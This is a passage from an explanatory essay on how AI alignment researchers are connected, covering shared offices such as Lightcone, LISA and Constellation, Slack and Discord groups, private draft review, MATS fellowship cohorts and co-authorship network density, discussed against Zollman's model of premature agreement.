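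In January 2023 Habryka and a colleague, Ben Pace, told members that the offices would close on 24 March. In the preceding weeks Pace had interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations, FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured, and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. Pace asked how the closure would affect them and how they thought the wider community was doing. Pace learned of several benefits of the offices and became more hopeful about building something similar in future. The announcement doesn't list them, so the most systematic evidence gathered about the offices remains mostly private.

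Pace's own impression was less favourable. Few new projects had come from collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together, and members had invested little in each other. Pace named a few exceptions, including a series of maths talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems come to have values. One possible reason for the overall pattern was that members mostly socialised elsewhere.

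If Pace was right, over a hundred people had regular access to the same rooms for more than a year, and most of the working ties among them already existed when they arrived. But Pace didn't count the projects, and an organiser can easily miss a conversation that changes what someone does next without leading to joint work. Such a conversation would still count as a tie in Zollman's model.

In October 2022, Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers had found it hard to think clearly in the social environment of the time. Many had said that leaving Berkeley, or keeping some distance from the core of the community, gave them better ideas, but Habryka did not know whether the evidence supported their sense of being more productive. People who move away also avoid meetings and parties, which could have helped as much as hearing fewer opinions.

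The mechanism Habryka had in mind also differs from Zollman's. In Zollman's model, researchers give up on an approach because they have seen bad results. Habryka described feeling worried and stressed about being left out of some inner circle, and feared that founding the offices had made this worse by entrenching a social hierarchy. Some ideas, such as slowing down AI progress, seemed to Habryka very hard to raise in that community. A researcher who drops an unpopular idea to avoid being excluded has learned nothing about whether it works, so being more patient with the evidence would not solve the problem.

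Pace recalled someone who joined the offices to work on a project and was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two influential early alignment researchers. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find, they replied that they didn't know much about him, but that a colleague often used the phrase. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how people in an office can pick up a judgement from a colleague without learning the reasons for it.

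Lightcone's choice of whom to admit also narrowed the group. It invited people whose work it respected, and people and organisations in good standing with the wider community, for example because they had widely read research or a major funder. It kept out people it thought would put others off. In the final year, Pace chose mainly on the basis of good standing. Habryka admitted giving in to strong social pressure to exclude some interesting but slightly awkward people, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

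The offices closed mainly because Habryka had lost trust in the community they served, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been one of its major funders. He no longer wanted to help the community grow. That worry makes most sense if the offices were at least somewhat good at connecting people, so the closure is only weak evidence that they failed to do so.

### What LISA's members report

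Members of LISA describe more new ties. In testimonials LISA published around the end of 2023, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research credits the office with useful discussions over lunch and dinner and with several research collaborations. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs met the company's first full-time research hire there, and says members can often refer each other to people in government and other labs. When Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact needed extra teachers at the last minute for a workshop with the UK government, he found them through the office.

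Henry Sleight's account directly contrasts with Pace's. Sleight, who was running a fellowship in the building, reports that one of the fellowship's scholars took a job with a member organisation. Several others started projects with LISA members who, to Sleight's knowledge, they hadn't worked closely with before. The Lightcone Offices had also hosted fellows from the same programme, many of them for two and a half months, so the contrast isn't simply between newcomers and established researchers.

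LISA chose which testimonials to publish, and four of the five people who wrote them were on its advisory board. The testimonials are specific enough to believe, and they establish that hiring, referrals and joint work do happen. They can't show how often, because a host is unlikely to publish a testimonial from a member who formed no ties there.

Lists of papers have a similar problem. In a funding application, LISA named five papers with authors who worked mainly from its office, including *The Reversal Curse*. Four of the five were public by the end of September 2023, the month the office opened. The office can't have brought those teams together unless they had already been sharing a workspace.

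Constellation's *Network & Research* says that some papers exist only because their authors met at Constellation. It features four publications but doesn't say which of them, if any, began that way. Constellation's call for fellows describes how this can happen. Someone mentions a project over lunch, someone else offers an idea or help, and they soon start working together. That is plausible, but two alignment researchers in Berkeley might have met anyway, at a conference, through a mentor or in the comments under a post.

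### Does sharing a building cause collaboration?

To test whether sharing an office creates ties, a study needs people who ended up near each other for reasons unrelated to whether they wanted to work together. The economist Christian Catalini's 2018 paper *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* uses such a case from the Jussieu campus in Paris. Asbestos removal limited where the campus could put its laboratories, so some labs gained neighbours they hadn't chosen and others lost old ones.

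Sharing a location made two labs about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. When neighbouring labs later moved apart, they didn't collaborate any less, which suggests that proximity mattered mainly because it helped them get to know each other.

An experiment at Harvard Medical School tested the effect of much briefer contact. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* reported in 2017 that two researchers in the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two in different sessions, though the chance rose only from 0.16% to 0.28%. Because the assignment was random, differences between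 the people can't easily explain the result.

These numbers help explain Pace's impression. A hundred people with permanent access to an office form 4,950 pairs. At the rates in the Harvard experiment, about eight of those pairs would have worked together without the extra contact and about 14 with it. An organiser who saw six additional collaborations spread over many months might well have said there were few, even though contact had raised the rate by three-quarters. The rates for alignment researchers could be very different, since the experiment measured applications for one grant after a single session.

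The Paris study is the closer match because it followed people who worked near each other for long periods. But its labs were neighbours largely by accident, while alignment offices pick their members, often from people who already know each other's work. Catalini found the largest effects for pairs that were hard to bring together, so the effect is probably smaller in an office full of established alignment researchers. It should be larger for trainees, visitors from abroad and people arriving from other fields.

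### From talking to agreeing

Catalini also found that neighbouring Paris labs became more similar in their topics and in the literature they cited, while labs that moved apart became less similar. This matters more for the worry about premature agreement than the number of joint papers does, because two groups can drift towards the same few research directions without collaborating.

Labs that work on the same topics can still reach different conclusions. Rivals often cite the same papers but disagree about what they mean. Similar topics are a warning sign only if they mean that some approach has lost its last supporters.

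Some alignment researchers say that office conversations shaped what they chose to work on. Constellation quotes Sam Marks of Anthropic, who calls talking to researchers there essential to forming views on how AI could become dangerous and which research to prioritise. It also quotes Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind, who says that many of the ideas encountered there later became highly influential, both in the field and in Jenner's own work. These quotations are the strongest signs that office conversations affect the choice of research, but Constellation selected them as praise, and they don't show whether other people in the building ended up with the same priorities.

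A survey that found broad agreement inside an office wouldn't show that the office had caused it. Constellation gives long-term access to people whose work already fits its mission, and its members and LISA's may also share a funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses* records two grants totaling $16.75 million. Open Philanthropy also gave LISA £640,000 over two years for its London office and later added £563,600 in general support. To separate the effect of talking from the effect of selection, someone would have to compare people who got a desk with similar applicants who didn't.

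LISA's founders, Fox and colleagues, took the risk of groupthink seriously. They planned to support a wide range of research agendas so that the agendas wouldn't all fail for the same reason, and said that if the office was diverse enough, some of its ideas should fail. Zollman's model supports much the same approach, though it is harder to follow when people share a building and eat together every day.

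Constellation's six-month limit for visiting fellows might unintentionally help preserve differences in how researchers think. The Paris labs kept collaborating after they moved apart, but their research became less alike. If alignment researchers behave the same way, fellows who go home could keep their contacts but gradually lose some of the shared assumptions. This wouldn't happen to people with permanent desks, because they stay in the office.

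## What passes through Slack groups, drafts and other private channels?

Visiting fellows who leave Constellation can keep talking to people there through Slack, private messages and comments on drafts. Researchers who have never shared an office use the same channels. Much of the field's conversation probably happens this way, but nobody seems to have published a dataset of messages from any alignment Slack, Discord server or mailing list. The available evidence is a directory of groups and researchers' written accounts of how they communicate.

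### Who can join

Slack and Discord are chat services that sort a group's conversation into channels by subject. At the end of March 2026, the AISafety.com directory *Communities* listed more than 200 groups. About two dozen used Slack and more than 50 used Discord. Many of the listed groups are student societies, local meet-ups or campaign groups, where an alignment researcher would rarely expect to hear about a new result first. The directory rates how active each group is but almost never gives its size.

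| Who can join | Group | Activity, March 2026 | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | AI Alignment Slack | Very active | "Thousands" |
| Anyone | EleutherAI's Discord server | Very active | Over 22,000, around 2023 |
| Anyone | Mech Interp Discord, for interpretability projects | Very active | None found |
| People invited through a course | BlueDot Impact's Slack | Very active | None found |
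| People with an invitation | Cyborgism, a Discord server on using AI to speed up alignment work | Active | None found |
| People with an invitation | Alignment Ecosystem Slack, for people building the field | Inactive | None found |
| Not stated | AI Safety Google Group, a mailing list for people entering technical research | Active | None found |

*Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the directory's home page, gives the AI Alignment Slack's membership as "thousands". If that means at least 2,000, and the 2025 estimate of 600 full-time technical staff is right, at least 70% of the members are not full-time technical staff. Many are probably students or people hoping to enter the field.

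The directory lists no private mailing list for established researchers. It includes LISA, FAR Labs and Mox as places to work but mentions no online workspace for any of them. Fellowships, companies and research teams can run workspaces that outsiders never see. Established researchers may therefore talk most freely in the groups that are hardest to count.

Some groups fade as people lose interest in their subject. The Discord server for shard theory, which Pace had named as one of the exceptions at the Lightcone Offices, was inactive by March 2026.

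### What people share before they publish

Much of what passes through these groups isn't research. AISafety.info's *Join a community* separates groups for detailed strategic and technical discussion from groups for general support or a single activity, such as volunteering. Private messages also help people find work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew and could message.

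People discussing research can say things that a paper would leave out. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, advises authors to build each paper around one to three claims, because readers remember only a few sentences. He regrets that papers usually omit how an experiment went wrong, what fixed it and what the researcher misunderstood for months. He also values negative results and failed replications, but thinks many reviewers don't.

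A doctoral student whose interpretability method stops working on larger models could post one graph of the result on Slack the same day, without writing a paper. Someone might reply that they had seen the same thing, or ask about a setting that explains the failure.

If researchers share failures mainly through private channels, well-connected researchers will hear about them first, while outsiders see mostly successes. In Zollman's model, by contrast, anyone who sees a researcher's results sees the bad ones along with the good. If failures are filtered out of public view, insiders would drop an approach sooner and outsiders would keep trying it. The outsiders would waste effort repeating real failures, but if a bad result was misleading, their continued work could reveal that.

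Private conversation can also be faster. One alignment researcher moved a disagreement from forum comments to private messages and estimated that they came to understand each other about five times as quickly. Replies were immediate, and neither person had to justify points the other already accepted. The researcher then published a summary, but doubted that the messages would still make sense two months later.

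### Comments on drafts

Researchers also send drafts to colleagues, often as Google Docs, where readers can comment on particular lines. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2019, the user who started it reported that drafts about AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public.

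Authors said they worked this way because they could choose the best critics and make embarrassing mistakes in private. One author also felt more obliged to answer people he had asked for help than strangers in a comment section. Commenters mainly liked that they could be less careful. One estimated that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long.

A few early readers are therefore the first to test a draft. If they find a serious mistake, the author can fix it before it misleads anyone else. But if the author disagrees with an objection or has no room for it, later readers see the claim without the objection.

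Authors who share drafts privately choose their own reviewers, and may choose people who think as they do. A defender of the practice conceded that the reviewers could form an echo chamber, but hoped that public argument after publication would correct it. He thought outsiders could earn invitations to review drafts by commenting well in public. Another participant replied that people generally don't watch for such commenters.

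Even the user who started the discussion had seen a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for access. This user worried about not being invited again after one poor comment. Rohin Shah had occasionally had the same worry, though not strongly.

Private comments don't always lead to a conversation. One critic sent comments on a draft of an OpenAI statement about its plans for advanced AI, hoping to discuss them with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The critic thought Altman had cut and reworded some passages without engaging enough with their main disagreements. The critic published blunter versions of several comments in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

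Private drafts may also let groups form different assumptions without noticing. One forum writer who saw a small sample of unpublished documents on AI governance found that they all seemed to assume a reasonable investment in technical work could make a competitive AI system safe. Technical researchers, meanwhile, often discussed a different kind of global coordination as necessary for safety. People in either group could have questioned the other's assumptions only if they had seen the documents.

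A planned journal might make some of this criticism public. *An Alignment Journal* describes a system that would pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews and have them write an abstract that synthesizes the work.

### Papers on X

Researchers also share papers publicly on X, formerly Twitter, which can be nearly as quick as these private channels. Adam Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a machine-learning conference. Marius Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

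A post on X has room for little more than a conclusion and a picture. Nanda suggests designing a paper's main diagram to catch people's eye as the first image in a thread.

Attention on X is also very uneven. In *Some observations from tracking Twitter*, AI researcher Jason Wei logged 83 posts between February 2022 and May 2023, while Wei's following grew from 378 to about 23,600. About 12,500 of the new followers arrived within a day of a logged post, and ten posts brought in 8,100 of those. The two most successful posts announced new jobs. A post about Chinese proverbs in AI got 2,200 likes, more than the announcement that Wei had become a research scientist at Google.

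Wei works on AI in general, and one account can't represent alignment researchers. Still, if their attention is distributed similarly, a few posts reach a large audience and most reach few people. The widely read posts needn't be the ones with the best evidence. Wei stopped tracking likes and followers partly because tracking them had encouraged him to think up jokes.

### One large workspace or many small ones

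As the number of groups grew, people disagreed about whether to keep adding more. In an exchange about a Slack for independent researchers, one person preferred opening a new channel in the AI Alignment Slack. Another defended having many separate spaces, citing network epistemology.

The defender compared research groups to animal populations at the edge of a species' range, which can lose the adaptations they need to spread into new territory if they keep breeding with animals from the centre. A small group that always keeps up with the main conversation might similarly never develop an unusual approach. The defender therefore wanted tight-knit groups with loose links to central hubs. Some would become delusional echo chambers, but that would do limited harm as long as one group found a solution that the others could verify. The argument is weaker for ideas that are hard to check, because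 other groups may not recognise a good one.

The case for gathering people in one place is that they can find each other more easily. The Alignment Forum had a similar aim. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the site as a way to centralise existing discussion.

Both arguments came up over a Discord server for interpretability projects. At AI Safety Camp, which organises research projects, 46 people made the same interpretability project their first choice, and many people interested in such work couldn't get in. *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* announced a server where they could form their own teams. A reader asked why they couldn't use EleutherAI's server, which already had active interpretability channels. The organisers replied that EleutherAI's server was good for keeping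 up with the field but unsuited to small projects, and that it discouraged beginners' questions.

The server's founder would have considered it a success even if it died out, as long as it started new projects whose teams moved to their own private Slacks. The open part of the conversation would then end just as the research was starting.

In 2022 someone set up a small Slack group to help people prepare for careers in AI safety by reporting their progress to each other. The organiser later judged it mostly unsuccessful, partly because members had no shared project or course to talk about.

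More workspaces don't necessarily make the field less densely connected. The AISafety.com directory recommends joining a few groups, and if all interpretability researchers joined the same five, a misleading result could reach them as easily as it would in a single group. A single large Slack can also be loosely connected if it contains channels that most members never open.

### What a study would need

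Membership lists would be the easiest records to collect. If two groups shared just three members, only those three could carry a result directly from one group to the other, and they might have high betweenness. Members of groups with no overlap could still meet on a forum or in an office.

Two people in the same Slack workspace don't necessarily read each other's messages. In a workspace with 3,000 members, there are about 9 million possible reading ties, counting each direction separately. If each member read messages from only 20 others in a week, 60,000 of those ties would exist, a density of 0.7%. Treating every pair of members as linked would give a density of 100%, which is about 150 times too high.

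Message counts would help, especially with times and channels, and with records of replies to show who answered whom and how soon. They would miss people who read without posting. Researchers would have to match usernames across platforms and separate research results from job adverts and jokes. They would also have to collect messages as they were posted, since Slack's free plan hides anything older than 90 days. To learn whether a message changed anyone's plans, researchers would have to ask members what they were working on before and after it.

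A study that relied on members' consent would have gaps in its data. If 60% of members agreed to take part, and their decisions were independent, both people would have agreed in only 36% of pairs. The people who refused might be those who say the most in private. Confidentiality is already normal at some of the field's events. For example, the press rules for FAR AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* keep conversations off the record unless a participant explicitly agrees otherwise.

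Researchers can collect messages from open servers without asking users, but people object to it. *Discord Unveiled*, a dataset of public Discord messages from 2015 to 2024, drew complaints that users, many of them teenagers, had never expected their jokes to end up in a database. Nobody seems to have used it to study alignment researchers, and it couldn't cover their private workspaces or drafts.

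Some researchers have published their private exchanges. In December 2022, Paul Christiano debated the difficulty of alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and a lightly edited transcript is public. Such transcripts show how two people argue, but people rarely publish the everyday messages in which someone mentions a failed experiment. A fellowship or office could collect data on everyday messages by asking everyone who joins its Slack to agree to share only the time, channel and sender of each message. The data would cover every pair of members, but only in one small group.

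## How do fellowship cohorts connect newcomers to the field?

Fellowships are one of the few settings where anyone has counted new ties between alignment researchers, because the organisers know who took part and usually survey them afterwards. The largest is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with established ones for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its initials formerly stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

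MATS reports that it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021, with over 215 research publications. It also says that 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. A January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, put the number of alumni at 446. Three-quarters of them would be about 335 people, or 30% of the 1,100 in the 2025 headcount of the field. One reader suspected that the headcount was too low by 50 to 100%, in which case MATS alumni would make up 15 to 20% of the field.

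### From application to job

About 2,200 people applied to the MATS fellowship for summer 2026, mentors reviewed roughly 600 of them, and about 120 got offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted who got in better than any other type of reference. This suggests that it helps to know someone in the field already, though such a reference may partly reflect relevant experience.

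Most fellows seem to be on their first fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 218 MATS alumni and found that 33 of them (15%) had done another fellowship before MATS.

Applicants to MATS apply to one or more streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS matches them. Fellows then meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. MATS (2026) describes a cohort that shares an office, meals and housing, and hears short talks about each other's research every week. A full-time fellow therefore spends far more of the week near other fellows than with a mentor.

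MATS also introduces fellows to people outside the cohort. That winter it held 12 seminars with guest speakers, speed meetings for potential collaborators, a lunch at FAR Labs, a dinner at Constellation and a career fair with 12 organisations. At the end, fellows presented their projects to each other and to researchers from around the Bay Area.

About three-quarters of MATS fellows now stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with less supervision. Of the 36 fellows in the four-month extension in spring 2024, about 16 worked from LISA in London, four worked from FAR Labs, and the rest worked remotely. The main programme had been in Berkeley, so the extension brought people with new Berkeley contacts to London.

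Fellows then look for jobs, and MATS names 29 employers and academic groups that have taken on its alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. But five months after the spring 2024 extension, three of the 18 alumni who answered a follow-up survey were unemployed. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. Someone without a job or an office has fewer ways to keep up the ties they made as a fellow.

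### Other programmes

ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering. Participants work through a set curriculum, often programming in pairs, so they mainly get to know each other. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants in small teams, and each team writes a paper with a supervisor. SPAR matches part-time participants with mentors, mostly remotely. AI Safety Camp is also part-time and mostly online, and forms teams around projects that team leaders propose. The remote programmes can include people who can't move to Berkeley or London, but their participants are unlikely to overhear what another team has found.

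People who go through more than one programme connect the cohorts. Clay found 13 people who moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The true numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. Across nine fellowships, including several in governance, 139 of 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

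### What alumni reported

In September 2024, MATS published a survey that asked alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021-22 to summer 2023) about the connections they had made. In the first half of 2024, 72 people replied. They made up 46% of those alumni, which implies a total of about 157.

Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about. Nearly half (46%) said they would still benefit from more connections to collaborators. More respondents called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value (82%) than said the same of mentorship (72%).

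Some of these connections remained a source of information long after the programme ended. One respondent had met researchers who later asked them for comments on drafts and discussed future work with them. Another had joined LISA because of MATS and was getting information from friends in several organisations. These connections resemble the ties in Zollman's model.

People who stayed in the field were probably more likely to answer, since those who had left had less reason to fill in a survey about collaborators. At the time, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. About 45 respondents had met a collaborator, so the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 85 or so alumni had met one, to 83%, if all of them had. It is probably somewhat below 63%. Still, not every respondent was happy with the programme, and one said it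 had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community.

The survey also can't show how many collaborators these people would have met without MATS. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026, and it could help to ask them and that summer's fellows a year later whom they were working with. The two groups might be fairly similar, though not identical, since information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors rated fellows in past cohorts.

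Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether fellows now make more ties. The winter 2023-24 cohort, which came just after those in the alumni survey, reported a median of five new professional connections and five potential collaborators. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a survey of 123 people from the third quarter of 2025. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

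According to that survey's summary, connections and credentials came up more often than skills, but skills rank first in the survey's table. The summary also includes a warning that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. If MATS had about 450 alumni by then, only about 27% took part, a much lower share than in 2024.

### The density of a cohort

The alumni survey report also says that the median fellow from summer 2023 met six potential collaborators. That cohort had 60 fellows, 50 in person and 10 remote. If all six were other fellows and every tie was mutual, the density of the cohort was

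$$\frac{60 \times 6 / 2}{60 \times 59 / 2} = \frac{180}{1{,}770} \approx 10\%$$

This density is probably too high for ties between fellows. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues), MATS got the figure of six by asking fellows at the beginning and end of the research phase how many people they could approach about working on a project together, and taking the difference. The question included people they had met elsewhere, so some of the six may have been mentors or researchers from nearby offices. If half were, the density would be 5%.

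The figure of six is also approximate, since the retrospective reports the average as six in one place and five in another. Answers varied widely, and the chart leaves out one fellow who went from 0 to 999 and explained that they now felt able to message anyone.

If a tie only means seeing someone's results, as in Zollman's model, the cohort was much denser. If the 50 fellows who attended in person all knew how each other's projects were going, they alone would form 1,225 ties, or 69% of all possible pairs in the cohort. Fellows seem to have talked about their projects a great deal. One said they spent all day telling each other which approaches would or wouldn't succeed, and thought this might have tripled the speed at which they improved their research ideas. Such fast exchange can end a search too early, though fellows also valued it.

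Cohorts have grown since then, and the number of MATS mentors has grown even faster. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) gives the numbers for summer 2025. The last column shows how the density would have changed if each fellow in every cohort had met six others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Density with six ties each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 10% |
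| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 | About 100 | 1.2 | 5% |

A cohort adds few ties relative to the size of the field. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023-24. That many people would form 124,750 pairs, so 180 new ties would raise the density by about 0.14 percentage points. A cohort can affect path length more, because its members come from different places and leave for different employers.

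### Links between institutions

Two mentors at different companies may never speak to each other, but if a fellow of one befriends a fellow of the other, the mentors are only three ties apart. Suppose the 15 mentors of summer 2023 had four fellows each. Without ties between the groups, the cohort would be 15 clusters of five people. If each fellow befriended three fellows from other groups, there would be 90 ties between groups, almost as many as the 105 possible pairs of mentors.

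Alumni can also become mentors. Nina Panickssery was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023, then joined Anthropic and has since mentored fellows at SPAR and MATS. Joseph Bloom worked with Neel Nanda in the winter 2023-24 cohort, later mentored a LASR team, and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. People with careers like these may have high betweenness, since they have worked with people at several institutions.

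MATS has also helped create new institutions. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without the program. Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could follow each other's research for months before committing to anything.

MATS chose these stories for its own website, but they show that the links exist. Clay's counts and the list of employers suggest that the links aren't rare, but neither shows how often results pass along them. In the spring 2024 extension, new fellows were building on a past fellow's research but didn't at first know about that person, even though both projects had come through MATS and the path between them was short. MATS regretted not introducing them sooner.

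### A few mentors, many newcomers

Mentors pass on opinions as well as contacts. In the alumni survey, one respondent said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another had gained a better picture of the field from seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties, and found it hard to say who had taught them what. A fellow from summer 2023 thought they would have worked on much less promising projects without their mentor's judgement.

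Mentors also influence what fellows work on. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows said they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter chose from a list or received a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. The autumn 2026 streams that MATS lists range from one that assigns the project's direction to one that gives fellows wide latitude to choose. Mentors' endorsements also help decide who gets an extension, so disagreeing with a mentor about what is worth studying may put a fellow's extension at risk.

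A mentor can reach far more people than the fellows they take on. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes a five-week online phase for about 32 people, of whom Nanda would keep about eight for the main programme. The other 24 or so would also have spent five weeks learning how he approaches research. Guest speakers have a similar reach, and six of the 11 who gave seminars in winter 2023-24 had also spoken to the previous cohort.

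The clearest sign of concentration is that 52% of the final presentations that same winter featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues wrote that, given the size of a cohort relative to the field, supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the field's make-up. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share. It already tried to choose mentors with different approaches, so that some would succeed if others failed. But in a reply to a critic of the summer cohort's projects, MATS said its funders' preferences partly determined which mentors it could support, and that it wanted more varied funding so that it could back more speculative work.

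Since then, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen from four to little more than one, which should make each mentor less influential. Mentors also change between cohorts. Ten of the 15 in summer 2023 had mentored in the previous programme, but only seven of the 23 listed for the following winter had mentored before. Fellows also seem to learn about approaches besides their mentor's. By the end of the summer 2023 programme, they rated their understanding of the main alignment organisations' research agendas 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale, though two fellows rated it lower.

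Fellows can understand a mentor's agenda without thinking it worth pursuing, and MATS's published surveys don't report whether fellows came to agree with their mentors. In Zollman's model, agreement between a mentor and a fellow does little harm if other mentors believe something else. A hundred mentors who disagree could each send a small group of newcomers in a different direction. The risk arises when the mentors already agree or choose projects together.

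Anthropic's mentors share one application and often supervise projects jointly, so a cohort may hear fewer independent views than the number of mentors suggests. At the start of the programme, the mentors pitch projects to their fellows, who have about a week to try them out before saying which they prefer. If a good project happens to give a poor result that week and the fellows discuss their results, it may end up with nobody working on it.

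## How closely does co-authorship join alignment researchers?

Mentors and fellows often publish their finished projects together, and the author list is a permanent public record of who worked with whom. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, is the most direct attempt to measure co-authorship in the field. It maps co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The students published their first results in 2026 and asked people in the field to check the list of papers.

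More than 95% of the authors belonged to one giant component. The students thought this suggested "a generally densely connected community", the kind that does worst in Zollman's model. But a network can have a giant component with very few ties.

### How the students chose the papers

The students wanted to collect the papers that people in the field consider canonical. They started with landmark papers and found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They compared their collection with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, the recommendations of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Boaz Barak's syllabus for a Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

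The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. In the students' network, two people have a tie if they co-wrote a paper.

This way of choosing papers makes a giant component more likely. A search for a prominent researcher's other work finds papers that share at least one author with the list, so each one joins that researcher's component. A random sample of 200 safety papers would probably split into more components. The big machine-learning conferences alone had more than 2,000 safety papers to sample from.

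The worry about premature agreement also concerns a somewhat different group of people from these authors. The 2025 headcount found about 600 full-time technical staff in the field, so at least two-thirds of the 1,815 authors were not among them. Some have probably left the field, and others may have joined a single safety paper while working mainly on something else. Researchers who publish mostly on the Alignment Forum are probably missing from the 1,815.

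### From one component to a dense network

The 1,815 authors form 1,646,205 possible pairs. As few as 1,723 ties, or 0.1% of those pairs, can connect 95% of the authors (1,724 people), because each tie after the first can bring in one new person.

The real density must be higher, since everyone on a paper has a tie to everyone else on it. An even split of authors among the papers would put nine or ten on each and produce 7,335 ties, the fewest possible. The density is therefore at least 0.45%, and the average author has at least eight co-authors. The students didn't report the actual density.

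They didn't report path lengths either, and these could be very short or very long. If each of the 200 papers has ten authors, the papers could form a chain, in which each paper shares one author with the next and the most distant authors are 200 co-authorship links apart. They could also form a star, in which one researcher appears on all 200 papers, nobody else appears on more than one, and no two authors are more than two links apart.

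| | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1,801 | 1,801 |
| Ties | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Density | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| Share of authors in the giant component | 100% | 100% |
| Longest path | 200 | 2 |

Both networks have about as many authors as the students' network, and all of them are in the giant component. If people passed on what they heard, a misleading result could reach everyone in the star within two steps but would need 200 to get from one end of the chain to the other. The real network is probably much closer to the star, because a few prominent researchers appear on many papers, but the 95% figure isn't enough to confirm that.

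### What long author lists do

A single paper with 100 authors connects only those 100 people, but it adds 4,950 ties, almost three times the minimum needed to connect 95% of the authors in the students' network. Ten such papers would raise the density of the whole network to about 3% if no two people appeared together on more than one of them, even with no ties from the other 190 papers.

Author lists in the students' sample are long, averaging at least nine names, since the 200 papers have 1,815 different authors. In a study of about 127,000 AI preprints, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found an average of 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025.

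People on a very long list may hardly know each other. The students therefore gave each tie a weight that shrinks as the number of authors, *n*, grows:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The students call this Newman's weighting, after the physicist Mark Newman, but his formula has no square root. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman assumes that scientists divide their time on a paper equally among their co-authors, so each tie gets a weight of 1/(*n* − 1). On a paper with five authors, the students' formula gives each tie a weight of 0.5 and Newman's gives 0.25.

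| Authors on the paper | Ties | Weight per tie, students | Weight per tie, Newman | Total weight, students | Total weight, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 497 | 50 |

A paper with 100 authors counts as much as 20 five-author papers under Newman's formula, and as much as 100 under the students' formula. The students' formula still reduces the influence of long author lists, but much less than Newman's does.

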